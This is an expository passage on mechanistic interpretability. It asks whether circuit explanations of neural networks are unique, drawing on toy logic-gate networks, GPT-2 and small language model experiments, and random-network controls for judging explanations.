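One way to look for omitted mechanisms is to remove the circuit and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* did this in four models, removing from each the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. The second search found almost nothing that could perform the task. The paper notes that a backup mechanism could still exist if it were spread over many connections or if finding it required different data.

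This check can also miss a compact backup that shares connections with the original circuit. In the AND and OR example, suppose the five-connection circuit includes A₃. Removing the whole circuit removes the connection from the OR gate to the output, so A₄ can't affect the output and the second search finds nothing. Cutting only the connection from A₃ would reveal A₄'s role, because the output would stay at 2.

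How much the omission matters depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to keep a behaviour going needs only one of the redundant mechanisms, but someone who wants to disable it has to find them all. A researcher who wants to disable it can still look for the smallest circuit, but needs a different test. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion, which compares the circuit with the model after removing the same parts from both, would reject the five-connection circuit. Cutting the connection from A₃ lowers the circuit's output to 1 but leaves the network's at 2. The smallest circuit that is both faithful and complete has all six connections.

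## Can different explanations pass the same tests?

An OR gate with both inputs on has two smallest sufficient circuits, one for each input. They are the same size, so we can't choose between them by counting components. If the same is true of trained networks, finding a small circuit that passes a test doesn't show that it is the only one. Researchers can't list all the alternatives in a large model, but they can check every candidate in a very small network.

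### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks that compute logic gates. Their main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They counted its explanations in two ways.

In one count, which started from circuits, the researchers ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and called a circuit perfect if it always gave the network's answer. For each perfect circuit, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates. A reading divides each neuron's activations into a range that means 0 and a range that means 1. It is consistent if applying the gates to these labels always gives the label of the next neuron's actual activation.

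The same neuron can be interpreted as more than one logic gate. If a neuron outputs x₁ + x₂, its activation is 0, 1, 1 or 2 on the four binary inputs. It looks like an OR gate if the boundary between off and on is placed between 0 and 1, and like an AND gate if it is placed between 1 and 2. The search keeps both interpretations unless one of them makes a later neuron impossible to explain.

For the other count, the researchers start from an algorithm, such as "OR but not AND", and look for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. To test a match, they patch the neurons' values from a run on one input into a run on another, make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the outputs. In a perfect match, the outputs are equal for every pair of inputs.

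The XOR network had 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 explanations. Starting from only two algorithms, the researchers found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. They consider most of these explanations incompatible, meaning that at the same level of detail, the explanations propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. The figure of 45,500 probably overstates the disagreement because the search counts every perfect circuit, not only the minimal ones, so some of the 85 may be another circuit plus a superfluous connection. But choosing the sparsest circuits still left more than one explanation.

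As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when counting from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when counting from algorithms. Training a network on up to four gates at once reduced the number, so these toy networks may exaggerate the problem for models that have to do many things with the same neurons. In a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Adding all the earlier layers to any of these gives a circuit for the whole network.

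### Which tests tell them apart?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a simple network to show why matching outputs isn't enough. The input X is 0 or 1, components A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. A circuit keeps some components and sets the others to 0.

| Circuit | Matches the output for both values of X? | Predicts the effect of forcing A to 1? | Predicts the effect of forcing B to 1? |
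|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | no | no | no |
| A | yes | yes | no |
| B | yes | no | yes |
| A and B | yes | yes | yes |

Three circuits match the network's output: A alone, B alone, and A and B together. A preference for small circuits rules out the third, but no rule that treats A and B alike can choose between the other two. Intervening on the components is a stricter test. When X is 0 and a researcher forces A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit that contains only B still outputs 0. Only the circuit with both components predicts the result of every intervention, so here the stricter test favours the larger circuit.

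This example is easy because we know which interventions to try, which is less clear in trained networks. The table shows how two leading candidates performed in a trained XOR network small enough for a researcher to list every subcircuit.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Outputs on the four inputs, with added noise, and far outside the training range | no reliable difference |
| Changing neurons inside the circuit, within their normal range | one candidate slightly ahead |
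| Changing neurons outside the circuit to extreme values | both fail, as do all the other circuits |
| Swapping activations between a clean run and a corrupted one | the same candidate clearly ahead |
| The same swaps on versions of that candidate with different connections | all tie |

The swaps helped because they also tested whether the rest of the network could restore or disrupt the answer by itself. When the tests checked only whether a circuit was sufficient or necessary, several circuits scored perfectly. Even the full set of tests identified a group of neurons but not the connections between them.

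### Several circuits in one language model

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit that does the indirect-object task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, with only 96 in common. Each circuit always gives the right name a higher score than the wrong one when everything else is set to zero. Twenty such searches produced circuits with just 11 connections in common.

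This test checks only which of two names gets the higher probability. Circuits that pass stricter tests differ less from one another. With another search method, Edge Pruning, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6 per cent when they only had to favour the right name, and by 34 per cent when they had to match the model's whole output distribution.

Chen and colleagues also found three connections that produce the right name 86.7 per cent of the time by themselves. Removing any one of them from the full model has almost no effect, which the researchers take as evidence that no single connection is necessary. But removing any two lowers accuracy to about 31 per cent, so the model depends on them as a group.

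A group of neurons taken from an attribution graph may also contain alternative explanations. Researchers at Goodfire removed 18 such neurons from Qwen3-32B, and its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports similar experiments on three smaller models. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each riddle and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, such as who the film's main character is. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all.

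In many riddles, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the model's preferred answer. This happened in 3 of 10 riddles for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. These counts exclude riddles where even the full group of neurons failed to change the answer. It was more common when the model was unsure, happening in 13 of 15 riddles where the preferred answer led by less than 4 logits, compared with 4 of 13 where the lead was larger. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results.

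Arithmetic may explain part of this pattern. If each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by 0.5, five are enough to overturn a lead of 2, and the 12 can supply two separate groups of five. Overturning a lead of 4 takes nine neurons, so any two groups of nine must share some neurons.

### Different connections, same computation?

Circuits can have different connections and still work the same way. Makou and colleagues studied how five Pythia models copy a sequence of words. They extracted 75 circuits, varying only how common the words were. On average, circuits for words of different frequencies overlapped by 37 to 76 per cent, depending on the model. But connections found for only one frequency band were 81 to 97 per cent as helpful on the other bands as on that one. The researchers conclude that the circuits carry out the same computation. As a check, they trained small transformers to use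 two different rules, and their tests detected a difference in function.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports a less reassuring result for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Mahale varied the search method, ablation, scoring measure and other settings, taking every option from published work, then summarised each circuit by its size and whether it lies mainly in early, middle or late layers. Across the 7,561 combinations of settings that produced a circuit, pairs of summaries disagreed 73 per cent of the time. When Mahale compared only the layers, for circuits of the same size, the summaries disagreed 27 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits. The circuits' functions were also almost uncorrelated.

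Some of this disagreement arises because a different ablation or score changes what the circuit has to do. Makou and colleagues mostly kept those choices fixed, so the two results are compatible. Repeating one method may return different versions of the same computation, and changing the method may pick out different computations. The second possibility matters for Mahale's main concern, whether two competent auditors would give the same account of a model.

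### Explanations of untrained networks

Méloux and colleagues also found multiple explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. This suggests testing any method on a network with random weights to see whether it still gives a convincing explanation.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found activity that seemed to track the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper proposes a formal test for neural networks. Let T be the explanation's score on the trained network, for example its accuracy. The researcher applies the same method to B randomised networks and calculates:

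p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least T) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 randomised networks reaches T, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If 30 do, p is 31/101, or about 0.31, and the score is poor evidence of anything the network learned.

The researchers tried this on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a label from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model, predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing. But their results were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from those of probes on 100 randomised versions of the model. When probes predicted parts of speech, only the results from the middle layers were distinguishable.

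A probe can succeed on a random network because words carry a lot of information and random layers preserve much of it. A probe that beats chance therefore doesn't show that training created the structure. If a method works about as well on an untrained network, its explanation of a trained one needs stronger support, such as a clearly higher score or successful predictions about interventions.

These experiments don't show how often circuits or attribution graphs would fail the check. An untrained language model can't do the indirect-object task, so a researcher would have to test how well a circuit matches whatever the untrained model does instead. Even if a circuit passed the check, many other circuits in the trained model might pass too.

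### Explanations as estimates

A random control can rule out the explanation that any neurons would do, but other explanations may still pass the same test. Yavuz found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero lowered the right answer's lead by 27 per cent, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with values from other capital-city questions changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same on every question. The random control therefore did not rule out the possibility that these neurons supply a constant signal unrelated to the particular city.

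*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends stating such alternatives and testing them. It treats an explanation as a statistical estimate, which requires three choices: the questions the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and a measure of error. The score of an explanation e is then:

L(e) = average over the questions of the error between the network's answer and the answer e predicts

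A task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest L. In the network where A and B copy X, three explanations have zero error if we ask only about outputs, so the correct conclusion is that either component is enough, not that A is the mechanism. Asking about interventions as well makes the task identifiable. If some explanation answers every question exactly, including the new ones, adding questions can't increase the number of explanations that tie for the lowest L.

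Researchers would report an explanation's remaining error, any other explanations that score equally well, and how much the result varies with the data, random seed and settings. They would also compare the explanation with named alternatives, such as random weights, shuffled labels or a partly trained model. This needn't take much computation, since 20 randomised networks are enough for p to fall below 0.05.

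Researchers can still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, but the proposal makes that choice visible. It also exempts exploratory work that only generates hypotheses, and Ameisen and colleagues describe attribution graphs this way. A researcher who presents a graph as the model's mechanism would lose that exemption.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Several explanations can be true at different levels of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation relative to a chosen level of abstraction, so changing the level gives a different interpretation. For example, "the network computes XOR" and "the network computes OR but not AND" can both be right. A graph is then one description among several, and its reader needs to know the level. Differences in level don't resolve the conflicts that Méloux and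 colleagues counted, because they compared explanations at a single level. If a neuron is an OR gate in one explanation and an AND gate in another, changing the level doesn't reconcile them.

Someone with practical aims can reply that an explanation only has to predict what the model will do and help people control it. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and compare it to physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics assume different things but make the same predictions. The comparison works only for explanations that predict the same result for every intervention of interest. Circuits A and B predict the same outputs, but someone who relied on A alone would expect removing it to switch the output off, when B would keep it on. People who take the practical view give up the claim that a graph is "the" mechanism, and they still have to test the graph on the interventions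 it is meant to guide.

A realist can answer that the network does compute its output in one particular way, and that each small circuit is part of that mechanism and so at best an incomplete account of it. This is true of the network with A and B, where the full mechanism includes both. Chen and colleagues similarly think that the circuits they found in language models are meaningful, but that the behaviour comes from many partly redundant ones.

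None of these experiments searched for alternative attribution graphs, and Makou and colleagues leave open whether circuits made of features have the same problem. Repeating the calculation wouldn't reveal it, because the same transcoder and prompt always give the same graph. The single-layer and cross-layer graphs for the prompt about Zagreb and Copenhagen differ, which suggests that training another transcoder might reveal it.
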